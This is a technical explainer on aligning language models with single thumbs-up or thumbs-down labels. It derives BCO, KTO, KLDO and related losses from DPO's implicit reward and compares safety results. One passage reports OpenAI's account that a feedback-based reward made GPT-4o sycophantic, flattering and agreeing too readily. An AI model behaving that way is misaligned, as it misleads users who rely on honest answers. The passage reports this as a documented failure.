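# Aligning language models by classifying single responses as good or bad

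## Background: rewards, preferences and a language model used as a classifier

Alignment is the stage of training in which developers adjust a language model that already writes fluent text so that its answers suit the people who will use it. The best-known methods learn from comparisons, in which a person reads two answers to the same question and picks the better one. A smaller family of methods learns from single answers, each labeled "good" or "bad". Most of these methods score an answer by how much more probable it has become since alignment began, and use that score as the output of an ordinary yes-or-no classifier, like the one in a spam filter. Nearly all their techniques come from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that learns from comparisons.

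### Prompts, responses and log-likelihoods

A prompt, $x$, is the text a user sends to a language model, and a response, $y$, is the text the model returns. The model writes the response one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The probability of the whole response, $\pi(y|x)$, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. A model viewed as a probability distribution over responses to a prompt is called a *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning.

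These products are tiny, so practitioners work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

$$\log \pi(y|x) = \sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

This sum is the log-likelihood of the response. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 make a response with probability 0.01 and a log-likelihood of about −4.6, in natural-log units called nats. A response of twenty tokens can easily have a log-likelihood of −40, and a page of text can be several hundred below zero. Longer responses almost always have lower log-likelihoods, so the log-likelihood alone is a very poor measure of quality, and a usable score needs a baseline to compare it with.

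*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual order of training. In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next token on a very large body of text. In supervised fine-tuning, they keep the same objective but use data closer to the intended use, typically instructions with suitable responses. They then freeze a copy of the result as the reference model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and begin alignment from the same weights. The policy, which is the model being aligned, is therefore identical to the reference model at first, and any later difference between them comes from alignment.

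### Maximizing a reward without drifting too far

Before DPO, the standard method was reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers collect comparisons, fit a separate reward model that gives each response a number, and then train the policy to earn a high reward. Call that external reward $r^*(x,y)$. The objective, for each prompt, is

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r^*(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

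The second term penalizes the policy for diverging from the reference model. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x))$ over responses drawn from $\pi$; it is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without a penalty the policy can collapse onto a handful of high-scoring answers.

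This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big), \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\big(r^*(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the reward, then divides by $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to 1. This policy is optimal because substituting the definition of $\pi^*$ into the objective gives $\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second reaches its maximum, zero, only when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

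For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each a probability of 0.5, A has reward 1, B has reward 0, and $\beta = 1$. Then $Z = 0.5e + 0.5 \approx 1.86$, and the optimal policy gives A a probability of 0.73 and B a probability of 0.27. If $\beta$ is 0.1 instead, the probability of A rises above 0.9999. A smaller $\beta$ makes the optimal policy favor high-reward responses more strongly, while a larger one keeps it closer to the reference model.

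### The implicit reward

The step that made DPO possible was to run this formula backwards. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward:

$$r^*(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big] + \beta \log Z(x)$$

So anyone who has the optimal policy and the reference model can compute the reward, except for the last term, $\beta \log Z(x)$. That term is hard to compute exactly, because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every response the model could write. But it depends only on the prompt and is the same for every response to it, so it can be called a *prompt constant*.

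Drop the constant, put the policy still in training in place of the optimal one, write the difference of logarithms as the logarithm of a ratio, and what remains is the *implicit reward*:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$$

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times the difference between two log-likelihoods, so it needs no separate network. If a response has a log-likelihood of −40 under the reference model and −38 under the policy, the log-ratio is 2 and the implicit reward is $2\beta$. This is 0.2 at $\beta = 0.1$, a default that Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend for their own method. A log-ratio of 2 means the policy is about 7.4 times as likely as the reference model to write exactly that response. A response that has fallen from −40 to −43 gets −0.3, and one whose probability has not changed gets 0. Length mostly cancels in the subtraction, so a long response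 that goes from −400 to −398 also gets 0.2.

In the toy case, the implicit rewards at the optimum are 0.38 for A and −0.62 for B, whereas the true rewards are 1 and 0. The difference between the two rewards is correct, but both are too low by 0.62, which is $\beta \log Z$. Whether that error matters depends on how the training loss uses the implicit rewards.

### From a score to a yes or no

A binary classifier turns a real number $z$, its *logit*, into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. A logit of 0 gives 0.5, a logit of 2 gives 0.88, and large negative logits give probabilities near zero. Conversely, a probability $p$ has logit $\log(p/(1-p))$. If $\sigma(z)$ is the probability of "good", the probability of "bad" is $1 - \sigma(z) = \sigma(-z)$.

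The usual training loss for such a classifier is binary cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. The loss is $-\log \sigma(z)$ when the label is "good" and $-\log \sigma(-z)$ when it is "bad". At $z = 0$, where the classifier gives both labels equal probability, the loss is $\log 2 \approx 0.69$ for either label. At $z = 0.2$, it is 0.60 if the response was good and 0.80 if it was bad.

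Using the implicit reward as $z$ turns the language model and its frozen reference into a classifier of the model's own responses, so lowering the classifier's loss changes the probabilities the model assigns to them. At the start every implicit reward is zero, so every response gets 0.5. At $\beta = 0.1$, the response whose log-likelihood rose from −40 to −38 gets 0.55, and reaching 0.9 would take a total rise of about 22 nats. A small $\beta$ therefore lets the policy move far from the reference before the loss flattens out.

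### Comparisons and the DPO loss

DPO uses the same classifier, with a different logit. It relies on the Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of choice, under which the chance that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference in reward:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r^*(x,y_1) - r^*(x,y_2)\big)$$

In the toy case people would prefer A to B 73% of the time. Replace each true reward by the implicit reward plus its prompt constant, and the constant appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. It cancels. What is left is the loss that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, with $y_w$ for the preferred response and $y_l$ for the rejected one:

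$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the log-likelihood of the preferred response has risen from −40 to −38 and that of the rejected one has fallen from −35 to −36. At $\beta = 0.1$ the implicit rewards are 0.2 and −0.1, the logit is 0.3, and the loss is 0.55, down from 0.69 at the start. A gradient step raises the log-likelihood of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a weight of $\beta\,\sigma(r(x,y_l) - r(x,y_w))$. This weight is large when the rejected response has the higher implicit reward, and it shrinks as the preferred response's reward rises above the rejected one's. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the language model can degenerate.

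They also prove that two reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same optimal policy if they differ by a quantity that depends only on the prompt, so the prompt constant can be ignored here. With a method that uses one response at a time, the optimal policy is still the same, but the classifier's prediction is not. The predicted probability that A is good would be $\sigma(1) = 0.73$ on the true rewards and $\sigma(0.38) = 0.59$ on the implicit rewards at the optimum. The constant doesn't cancel because there is no second response, and much of the theory of single-response methods is about how to deal with this.

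### Paired and unpaired records

The two kinds of method need different data. The documentation for TRL, an open-source training library from the company Hugging Face, has a tiny example of each in Hugging Face's *Dataset formats and types*:

| Field | Paired record | Unpaired record |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "The sky is" | "The sky is" |
| Response | chosen: "blue."; rejected: "green." | completion: "blue." |
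| Judgement | the order of the two responses | label: True |

The library's DPO trainer expects paired records. Its trainers for binary classifier optimization (BCO) and Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO), two of the single-response methods, accept paired or unpaired records. Splitting pairs is easy, and a worked example in Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* turns two paired records into four unpaired ones. The library offers no conversion in the opposite direction, because a single response may have no counterpart. Splitting also changes what the data mean. A rejected response was judged worse than one particular alternative, but it may still have been good. Ethayarajh and colleagues, who split pairs this way for most of their experiments, call the assumption behind it naive.

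Unpaired records are easier to collect than comparisons because ordinary use of a product generates them. When a chat service shows a user one answer with thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, each click yields a prompt, a response and a label. A comparison needs a second answer and somebody willing to read both. *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) points out that judging $K$ responses one by one takes $K$ evaluations, while comparing every pair takes $K(K-1)/2$, which for ten responses is 10 evaluations against 45. In some tasks, pairs may not exist. *Learning from negative feedback, or positive feedback or both* (Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues, 2024) mentions code, mathematics and safety checks, where an attempt passes or fails and every attempt at a hard problem may fail.

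Abundant labels can still be poor. OpenAI uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback to help shape how its models behave, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its post about an April 2025 ChatGPT update. OpenAI's follow-up, *expanding on sycophancy*, reports that the update added a new reward signal built from this feedback. OpenAI's early assessment was that the signal, together with other changes that had each looked beneficial alone, may have made the model more sycophantic, meaning too eager to flatter and agree. The update used the feedback as one reward signal among several rather than in a classifier loss, but any method that fits such labels closely will also fit their flaws.

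### How the single-response methods arose

DPO appeared in May 2023, and within a year researchers were trying to adapt it to train without pairs. *ULMA* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2023), first posted on 5 December, introduced a point-wise version of DPO for single responses with binary or continuous labels, and combined it with learning from human demonstrations in one training step. In February 2024, Ethayarajh and colleagues introduced KTO, which measures the implicit reward from a reference point and passes it through a sigmoid modelled on how people weigh gains and losses. KTO drew attention to the idea of training without pairs by matching or beating DPO on models of 1 to 30 billion parameters, even though its only labels came from splitting DPO's preference pairs into single responses.

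Noise contrastive alignment (NCA), which Chen and colleagues proposed in the same month, also uses single responses, but it trains a classifier to predict whether a response came from the ideal policy or from the reference model. Later in 2024, Jung, Han and colleagues (2024) set out to explain why thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels are enough in *Binary Classifier Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, BCO, uses the plain classifier with the implicit reward as its logit and adds two corrections. Their main theorem relates BCO's loss to DPO's.

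In October 2024, Abdolmaleki and colleagues at Google DeepMind published preference-based maximum a posteriori policy optimization (PMPO), an expectation-maximization method that can learn from good responses only, bad responses only, or both. Unlike the other methods in this family, PMPO has no sigmoid in its objective for labelled data, which consists of log-likelihoods and a KL penalty.

The most recent of these methods is PRO, from May 2025. Guo, Li and Chen (2025), in *Proximalized Preference Optimization for Diverse Feedback Types*, showed that the DPO loss splits into a term that treats each response separately and a regularizer that needs no labels, and built PRO on this split. They did this partly because each earlier method handled only some kinds of feedback. By their account, KTO cannot use graded scores and NCA cannot use bare good-or-bad labels, while PRO accepts both, as well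 as pairs.

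## The classification loss for single responses and the policy it aims at

A developer who has collected ratings holds a set of good records, $D^+$, and a set of bad ones, $D^-$. The classifier loss that Jung and colleagues use in BCO takes the implicit reward of each response, subtracts a number $\delta$, and applies binary cross-entropy to the result:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[-\log \sigma(r(x,y)-\delta)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[-\log \sigma(-(r(x,y)-\delta))\big]$$

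The reward shift $\delta$ is the implicit reward at which a response gets a probability of 0.5, so it marks the boundary between the two labels. BCO sets $\delta$ from a moving average of the implicit rewards. With $\delta = 0$, the formula is the plain classifier loss. The loss is averaged separately over the good and bad sets, so 900 good records and 100 bad ones have equal total weight, and each bad record counts nine times as much as each good one.

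### The gradient and one training step

The derivative of $-\log\sigma(z)$ is $-\sigma(-z)$. The reference model never changes and the training step treats $\delta$ as a constant, so the gradient acts only through the policy's log-likelihood:

$$\nabla \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D^+}\big[\sigma(-(r-\delta))\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big] + \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{D^-}\big[\sigma(r-\delta)\,\nabla \log \pi(y|x)\big]$$

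Each example's weight is the probability the classifier gave to the wrong label, which is $\sigma(-(r-\delta))$ for a good response and $\sigma(r-\delta)$ for a bad one. At $\delta = 0$, a good response with an implicit reward of 0.2 has a weight of 0.45, and one with a reward of 3 has a weight of 0.05.

Cai and colleagues found a connection between supervised fine-tuning and learning from single labels when they built ULMA, and one such connection is visible in the gradient. If the weight on a good response were always 1, the good half of the formula would be $\beta$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning. The classifier loss therefore fine-tunes on good responses, with less weight on those it already scores as good, and trains against bad responses, with less weight on those it already scores as bad.

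Jung and colleagues show that, with both reference points at zero, KTO's sigmoid value function gives its gradient on a good response an extra factor $\sigma(r)$. For a good response with a logit of −4, the classifier loss gives a weight of 0.98, while KTO gives 0.018. Jung and colleagues count this against KTO, since the model learns least from the examples it gets most wrong. This criticism is fair if the labels are right. But if the thumbs-up was accidental, KTO's small weight limits the harm, while the classifier loss pushes the model hard towards a bad answer.

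One training step looks like this:

```
for a batch of records (x, y, label):
    logp     = log-likelihood of y under the policy
    logp_ref = log-likelihood of y under the reference model
    r = beta * (logp - logp_ref)
    z = r - delta                      # delta is a constant here
    loss = mean(-log(sigmoid(z)))  over the good records
         + mean(-log(sigmoid(-z))) over the bad records
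    update the policy to lower loss
```

The step generates no text, and a developer can compute `logp_ref` for the whole dataset once, before training starts.

### What an unrestricted classifier would learn

Ignore for a moment that the implicit reward comes from a language model, and let the classifier assign any number at all to each record. Write $p^+(x,y)$ for the probability of drawing a given record from the good set and $p^-(x,y)$ for the probability of drawing it from the bad set. With $z = r - \delta$, the record contributes $-p^+\log\sigma(z) - p^-\log\sigma(-z)$ to the loss. Setting the derivative to zero gives $\sigma(z) = p^+/(p^+ + p^-)$, which means

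$$r(x,y) - \delta = \log\frac{p^+(x,y)}{p^-(x,y)}$$

A record four times as common among the good records as among the bad ones gets a logit of 1.39, or a probability of 0.8. A record equally common in both gets a logit of 0, or a probability of 0.5.

To see what policy this implies, suppose that the reference model wrote every response, that both sets contain the same prompts in the same proportions, and that raters mark response $y$ good with probability $s(x,y)$. Let $S(x)$ be the share of the reference model's responses to $x$ that raters approve. Then $p^+(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,s/S$ and $p^-(y|x) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,(1-s)/(1-S)$. In the ratio, the reference model's probability cancels:

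$$\frac{p^+(x,y)}{p^-(x,y)} = \frac{s(x,y)}{1-s(x,y)} \cdot \frac{1-S(x)}{S(x)}$$

The left-hand factor is the odds of "good", and the other one depends only on the prompt. Substituting this into the definition of the implicit reward and solving for the policy gives

$$\pi(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{s(x,y)}{1-s(x,y)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

The policy multiplies the reference model's probabilities by the odds of "good", raised to the power $1/\beta$.

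A natural way to derive a point-wise version of DPO, the kind of loss Cai and colleagues introduced, is to assume that raters approve a response with probability $\sigma(r^*(x,y))$, where $r^*$ is the true reward. The odds of approval are then $\exp(r^*)$, and the target policy is $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(r^*/\beta)$ divided by its sum over responses, which is the optimal policy of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. Under these assumptions, training on thumbs-up labels has the same target policy as training on comparisons.

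The cancellation works for any writer, as long as the same one produced both sets of responses. If a strong model wrote the good responses and a weak one wrote the bad, the ratio also depends on which model wrote the text, and the policy will learn to imitate the strong model's habits, including those no rater cared about. A mismatch between the prompts in the two sets also distorts the ratio.

### What a β of 0.1 does to the odds

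The exponent $1/\beta$ is 10 at the common setting $\beta = 0.1$. This table shows the factor by which the target policy favors a response over one that raters approve half the time:

| Chance of "good" | Odds | Factor at β = 1 | Factor at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 55% | 1.22 | 1.22 | 7.4 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 1.5 | 58 |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | about 1 million |
| 90% | 9 | 9 | about 3.5 billion |

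These factors are very large to infer from thumbs-up clicks, and they also magnify the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier overestimates the odds for a response by 20%, the target policy makes that response six times too likely.

In practice the factors are less extreme than they look, because a long response spreads them over many tokens. A factor of a million is about 14 nats, which over 200 tokens is 0.07 nats each, or a rise of about 7% in each token's probability. Training also tends to stop far short of the target. Still, at $\beta = 0.1$ the target policy puts nearly all its probability on the responses the classifier rates highest.

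### The constant that one global shift cannot supply

The derivation above let the classifier assign any number to any record, but a language model can't do this because its probabilities over all responses to a prompt must sum to one.

Suppose a prompt has two responses, A and B, and the reference model gives each a probability of 0.5. Raters approve A 80% of the time and B 20%. The ideal logits are then 1.39 and −1.39, and at $\beta = 1$ the target policy gives A a probability of 0.94 and B 0.06. The implicit rewards of that policy are 0.63 and −2.14. Both are below the ideal logits by the prompt constant $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is 0.75 here, so setting $\delta = -0.75$ corrects them. On another prompt, where raters approve each response half the time, the target policy is the reference model itself. The implicit rewards are 0 and the right shift is 0, so no single $\delta$ is correct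 for both prompts.

The damage is moderate in this example. If $\delta$ is 0, the policy with the lowest loss on the first prompt, among those whose probabilities sum to one, gives A a probability of 0.89 instead of 0.94.

Prompts where nearly all responses are good or nearly all are bad cause more trouble. Jung and colleagues note that the average implicit reward over the reference model's own responses equals $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi)$, which starts at 0 and never rises above it. So if raters approve every answer to an easy question, the loss pushes up the probability of whichever answers are in the data, and that probability has to come from other answers that are just as good.

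Related methods estimate the constant separately for each prompt. The earlier method direct reward optimization (DRO) trains a second network to predict $\beta \log Z(x)$ alongside the policy. *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning* (2025) argues that this network can be unstable and that its training becomes coupled to the policy's. It instead computes the constant directly from the rewards of all the responses recorded for a prompt, which helps when prompts repeat. With one response per prompt, however, a plain average of exponentiated rewards gives back that response's own reward, and subtracting it leaves no signal to train on.

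For the one-response case, *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (2026) describes training a separate predictor that takes only the prompt (and information about how the data were collected) as input. If the reward is simply 1 for success and 0 for failure, the predictor only has to estimate the success rate $S(x)$ of the model that wrote the responses, because

$$Z(x) = 1 - S(x) + S(x)\,e^{1/\beta}$$

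At $\beta = 0.1$, $e^{1/\beta}$ is about 22,000. Raising the success rate from 0 to 1% increases $\beta\log Z$ from 0 to 0.54, while raising the rate from 1% to 50% increases $\beta\log Z$ only to 0.93. The estimated constant therefore depends heavily on how well the predictor distinguishes prompts with a 0% success rate from those with a 1% rate, which is hard to do from sparse labels. The same paper describes learning the constant as an intercept during training, with its gradients kept out of the policy, and warns that an imperfect predictor gives the policy a slightly wrong gradient.

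### When the label is certain

When labels are deterministic, as with right and wrong answers to an arithmetic problem, the good and bad sets have no response in common. The ratio $p^+/p^-$ is then infinite for every good response and zero for every bad one, so the loss has no finite minimizer. It approaches zero without reaching it as the logits grow in magnitude.

Because probabilities sum to one, the good responses to a prompt cannot all rise without limit. If the data come from the reference model, then for any fixed $\delta$ the best policy multiplies the probability of every good response by the same factor, $1/S(x)$, and drives the probability of the bad ones to zero. An equal factor is best because the loss on good responses is a convex function of that factor. In the limit, the policy is the reference model restricted to its correct answers, whatever the value of $\beta$. On a problem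 the reference model solves 1% of the time, each correct answer becomes 100 times as likely, which is an implicit reward of only 0.46 at $\beta = 0.1$.

Bad responses have no such floor, and training keeps lowering their log-likelihood. The weight on a bad response shrinks slowly as the classifier becomes more confident that it is bad. At $\beta = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, the weight falls to 1% only when the log-likelihood is 46 nats below the reference model's. That is a large drop for a short response, and the network changes that produce it can also affect other text.

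The same infinity is a problem for methods that estimate the ratio directly. *Direct Density Ratio Optimization* (Higuchi and Suzuki, 2025) fits the ratio of good to bad responses without assuming a model of how people choose, and proves that its estimate converges to the true distribution of preferred responses as the data grow. *Relative Density Ratio Optimization for Stable and Statistically Consistent Model Alignment* (Takahashi, Iwata and colleagues, 2026) reports that this ratio often diverges and makes training unstable. It instead uses the ratio of the good distribution to a mixture of good and bad, which can never exceed $1/\rho$ if good responses make up a share $\rho$ of the mixture. The method remains statistically consistent.

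Such a mixture can also turn up uninvited. Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback*, adapt a model to one user by treating that user's past writing as good and other people's as bad. Much of what other people write would suit the target user perfectly well, so the "bad" set contains good responses. With a share $\rho$ of them, the ideal logit cannot exceed $\log(1/\rho)$, which is 0.69 when half the set is really good. The correction by Ma and colleagues estimates how much loss the hidden good responses contribute, using the target user's own records, and subtracts it:

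$$\mathcal{L}^-_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{1}{1-\rho}\max\Big\{0,\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{others}}\big[-\log\sigma(-(r-\delta))\big] - \rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{user}}\big[-\log\sigma(-(r-\delta))\big]\Big\}$$

Taking the maximum with zero stops a flexible model from driving the estimate negative, which would mean overfitting. On five personalized writing tasks, the corrected loss consistently beat the baselines, including plain BCO and KTO. Its weakness is that the developer has to estimate $\rho$, which is not observed.

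### The loss as a measure of distance

Putting the ideal logits back into the loss shows how low it can go. Let $m = (p^+ + p^-)/2$ be the even mixture of the good and bad distributions. Since $p^+/(p^+ + p^-) = p^+/2m$, each half of the loss is $\log 2$ minus a KL divergence from $m$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\min} = 2\log 2 - \mathrm{KL}(p^+\|m) - \mathrm{KL}(p^-\|m) = 2\log 2 - 2\,\mathrm{JS}(p^+, p^-)$$

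The Jensen-Shannon divergence, JS, is the average of the two KL terms. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and $\log 2$ when they do not overlap. So the minimum loss ranges from 1.39, for labels unrelated to the responses, to 0, for labels that the responses fully determine. The prompt with the 80% and 20% responses has a minimum loss of 1.00.

The training loss therefore measures how different the good and bad responses are, not how good the policy is. A fast drop may only mean that the good responses are longer or came from another model. The formula gives a lower bound that the real loss may never reach, because a normalized policy with one global $\delta$ cannot produce every set of logits.

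Haldar, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, extended this reading to other alignment losses. They argue that each loss estimates a divergence between an "aligned" and an "unaligned" distribution. They match BCO with Jensen-Shannon divergence and KTO with total variation, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions.

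With equal weights and no reference point, KTO minimizes $1 - \sum(p^+ - p^-)\,\sigma(r)$. This loss is lowest when $\sigma(r)$ is 1 wherever $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$ and 0 wherever it is smaller, and the minimum is 1 minus the total variation distance between $p^+$ and $p^-$. KTO's ideal classifier therefore gives the same output for a response slightly more common among the good ones as for a response found only there, whereas the classifier loss would give them very different logits.

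According to *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, DPO estimates its own divergence, which has no closed form. This divergence is S-shaped and flattens out when the two distributions are already far apart. The paper attributes DPO's poor performance on safety data to this flattening, since refusing and complying are very different behaviors.

The same work introduces KLDO, the KL-divergence optimizer, whose loss comes from a standard formula for KL divergence:

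$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KLDO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{D^+}[r] + \log \mathbb{E}_{D^-}[e^{r}]$$

Adding the same number to every implicit reward leaves this loss unchanged, so KLDO needs no $\delta$. The prompt constant remains a problem because it differs between prompts. The ideal implicit reward is again $\log(p^+/p^-)$ plus a constant, so KLDO has the same target policy as the classifier loss. The two losses weight responses differently during training. KLDO gives every good response a weight of 1, however high its implicit reward already is, and gives most of the weight on the bad side to the bad responses with the highest implicit rewards. Because the logarithm of a small batch's average is a biased estimate, KLDO uses a moving average to correct its gradient.

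In *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, Haldar and colleagues tested the losses on safety, mostly with compliance–refusal data, in which the good response is a refusal if the prompt is harmful and an answer if it is harmless. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model, on SALAD, a collection of harmful requests. The attacks succeeded 59% of the time after training with DPO, 57% with KTO, 50% with KLDO and 45% with BCO. Across five models, KLDO had the best average rank at 1.4, followed by BCO at 1.6, and DPO was last at 3.8. A gap of 0.2 in average rank over five models is weak evidence that KL is the better divergence. The choice of data mattered more than the choice of loss. The same Qwen model trained with KLDO scored 92 on the paper's overall robustness measure with compliance–refusal data and 61 with ordinary preference data.

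A follow-up by Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, gives a general recipe that turns a divergence into a loss, and compares the results on two sizes of Qwen2.5. The total score averages robustness to attacks with general ability:

| Loss | Divergence | Total, 7B model | Total, 1.5B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | its own | 42.7 | 30.3 |
| KTO | total variation | 47.4 | 35.0 |
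| BCO | Jensen-Shannon | 53.6 | 44.3 |
| Recipe | Jensen-Shannon | 53.0 | 47.3 |
| Recipe | KL | 51.2 | 40.7 |
| Recipe | reverse KL | 63.9 | 57.1 |
| Recipe | Pearson χ² | 66.1 | 46.9 |

The KL row uses a different loss from KLDO, with an exponential where KLDO has the logarithm of an average. The Jensen-Shannon row uses the plain classifier loss with $\delta = 0$, since the recipe's formulas reduce to $-\log\sigma(r)$ on good responses and $-\log\sigma(-r)$ on bad ones, minus the constant $2\log 2$. BCO beats this loss by 0.6 points on the larger model and loses to it by 3.0 on the smaller, so this experiment gives no consistent sign that BCO's corrections help.

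The reverse KL row is harder to reconcile with the idea that the divergence explains the result. At their optima, the recipe's Jensen-Shannon, KL and reverse KL losses all imply the same policy, the reference model times $(p^+/p^-)^{1/\beta}$. Yet reverse KL scores 11 to 13 points above the other two on the 7B model and 10 to 16 points above them on the 1.5B model. The gap probably comes from how the losses change the model during a short training run. Reverse KL's loss on a bad response is $r$, so it pushes that response down with constant force, while the classifier loss pushes less as $r$ falls. On harmful prompts, the bad response is the one that complies. After reverse KL training, 9% of SALAD attacks succeeded against the 7B model, compared with 54% for the plain classifier loss. The stronger push also lowered the model's score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, to 51.9, compared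 with 54.7 for the classifier loss.

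## Why the classification loss is an upper bound on the paired loss

The main theorem of Jung and colleagues, which ties the classifier loss to DPO's, concerns triples of a prompt $x$, a preferred response $y_w$ and a rejected response $y_l$, whose implicit rewards are $r_w$ and $r_l$. If the preferred response gets the label "good" and the rejected one gets "bad", then

$$\mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(r_w - r_l)\big] \;<\; \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma(r_w) - \log\sigma(-r_l)\big]$$

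The left side is the DPO loss, and the right side is the classifier loss with no shift. If a policy has a classifier loss of 0.4 on some set of triples, its DPO loss on the same triples is therefore below 0.4.

### The proof

The theorem follows from a lemma about the sigmoid function. For any real numbers $a$ and $b$,

$$\log\sigma(a+b) > \log\sigma(a) + \log\sigma(b)$$

Since $\log\sigma(a) = -\log(1+e^{-a})$, the right side is minus the logarithm of a product, which expands to

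$$(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b}) = 1 + e^{-(a+b)} + e^{-a} + e^{-b}$$

The left side of the lemma is $-\log(1+e^{-(a+b)})$. The product $(1+e^{-a})(1+e^{-b})$ exceeds $1+e^{-(a+b)}$ by $e^{-a}+e^{-b}$, which is always positive, so its negative logarithm is smaller. Setting $a = r_w$ and $b = -r_l$ and averaging over the triples gives the theorem.

Jung and colleagues call $e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l}$ the error term, and they track it during training as a measure of how tight the bound is. But the error term sits inside a logarithm, so it is not the difference between the two losses. That difference is

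$$\text{gap} = \log\big(1 + (e^{-r_w}+e^{r_l})\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)\big)$$

When the policy ranks a pair correctly, $\sigma(r_w-r_l)$ lies between 0.5 and 1, and the error term is a fair guide to the gap. It is unreliable for badly misranked pairs. For example, with $r_w=-4$ and $r_l=4$, the error term is 109 but the gap is only 0.036, because both losses are close to 8.

### The gap as a probability

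The gap between the two losses reflects the chance that a rater who judges each response separately gives both the same mark. Suppose the rater marks a response good with probability $\sigma(r-\delta)$, where $\delta=0$, and the two responses have rewards of 1 and −1. The rater marks only the first good with probability 0.534, only the second with probability 0.072, and gives both the same mark with probability 0.393. Exactly one response is marked good with probability 0.607, and in 88% of those cases it is the first. This matches $\sigma(2)$, the Bradley-Terry probability for a reward difference of 2.

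This holds for any two rewards. Dividing the probability that only the first response is good by the probability that exactly one is good gives

$$\frac{\sigma(r_1-\delta)\,\sigma(-(r_2-\delta))}{P(\text{exactly one good})} = \frac{e^{r_1-\delta}}{e^{r_1-\delta}+e^{r_2-\delta}} = \sigma(r_1-r_2)$$

The numerator on the far left is the probability that the classifier gives to the labels "first good, second bad". Multiply through by the denominator, take minus the logarithm, and let the first response be the preferred one:

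$$\underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_w-\delta)-\log\sigma(-(r_l-\delta))}_{\text{classifier loss}} = \underbrace{-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)}_{\text{DPO loss}} \;-\; \log P(\text{exactly one good})$$

The last term is the gap between the two losses, and it is positive because the probability is below 1, so the identity gives a second proof of the theorem. It also shows that the classifier loss scores the policy on both labels, while DPO assumes the labels differ and scores only which response got which.

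Here are the values for four pairs of rewards, with $\delta=0$:

| $r_w$, $r_l$ | DPO loss | P(exactly one good) | Gap | Classifier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 1.386 |
| 1, −1 | 0.127 | 0.607 | 0.500 | 0.627 |
| 3, 1 | 0.127 | 0.291 | 1.235 | 1.362 |
| 3, −3 | 0.002 | 0.910 | 0.095 | 0.097 |

The first row is the start of training, when every implicit reward is zero and the gap makes up half of the classifier loss. In the last row, the gap is small in absolute terms but makes up 97% of the classifier loss. So when training goes well, the bound tightens, but a shrinking share of the classifier loss concerns the order of the two responses.

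A training log may not match the first row, because some code averages the loss over all records instead of adding the good half to the bad half. The log then starts at 0.693, exactly like DPO's. This halved loss is not an upper bound on the DPO loss. For the misranked pair above, it is 4.02, while the DPO loss is 8.00.

### The same step in exams and medical studies

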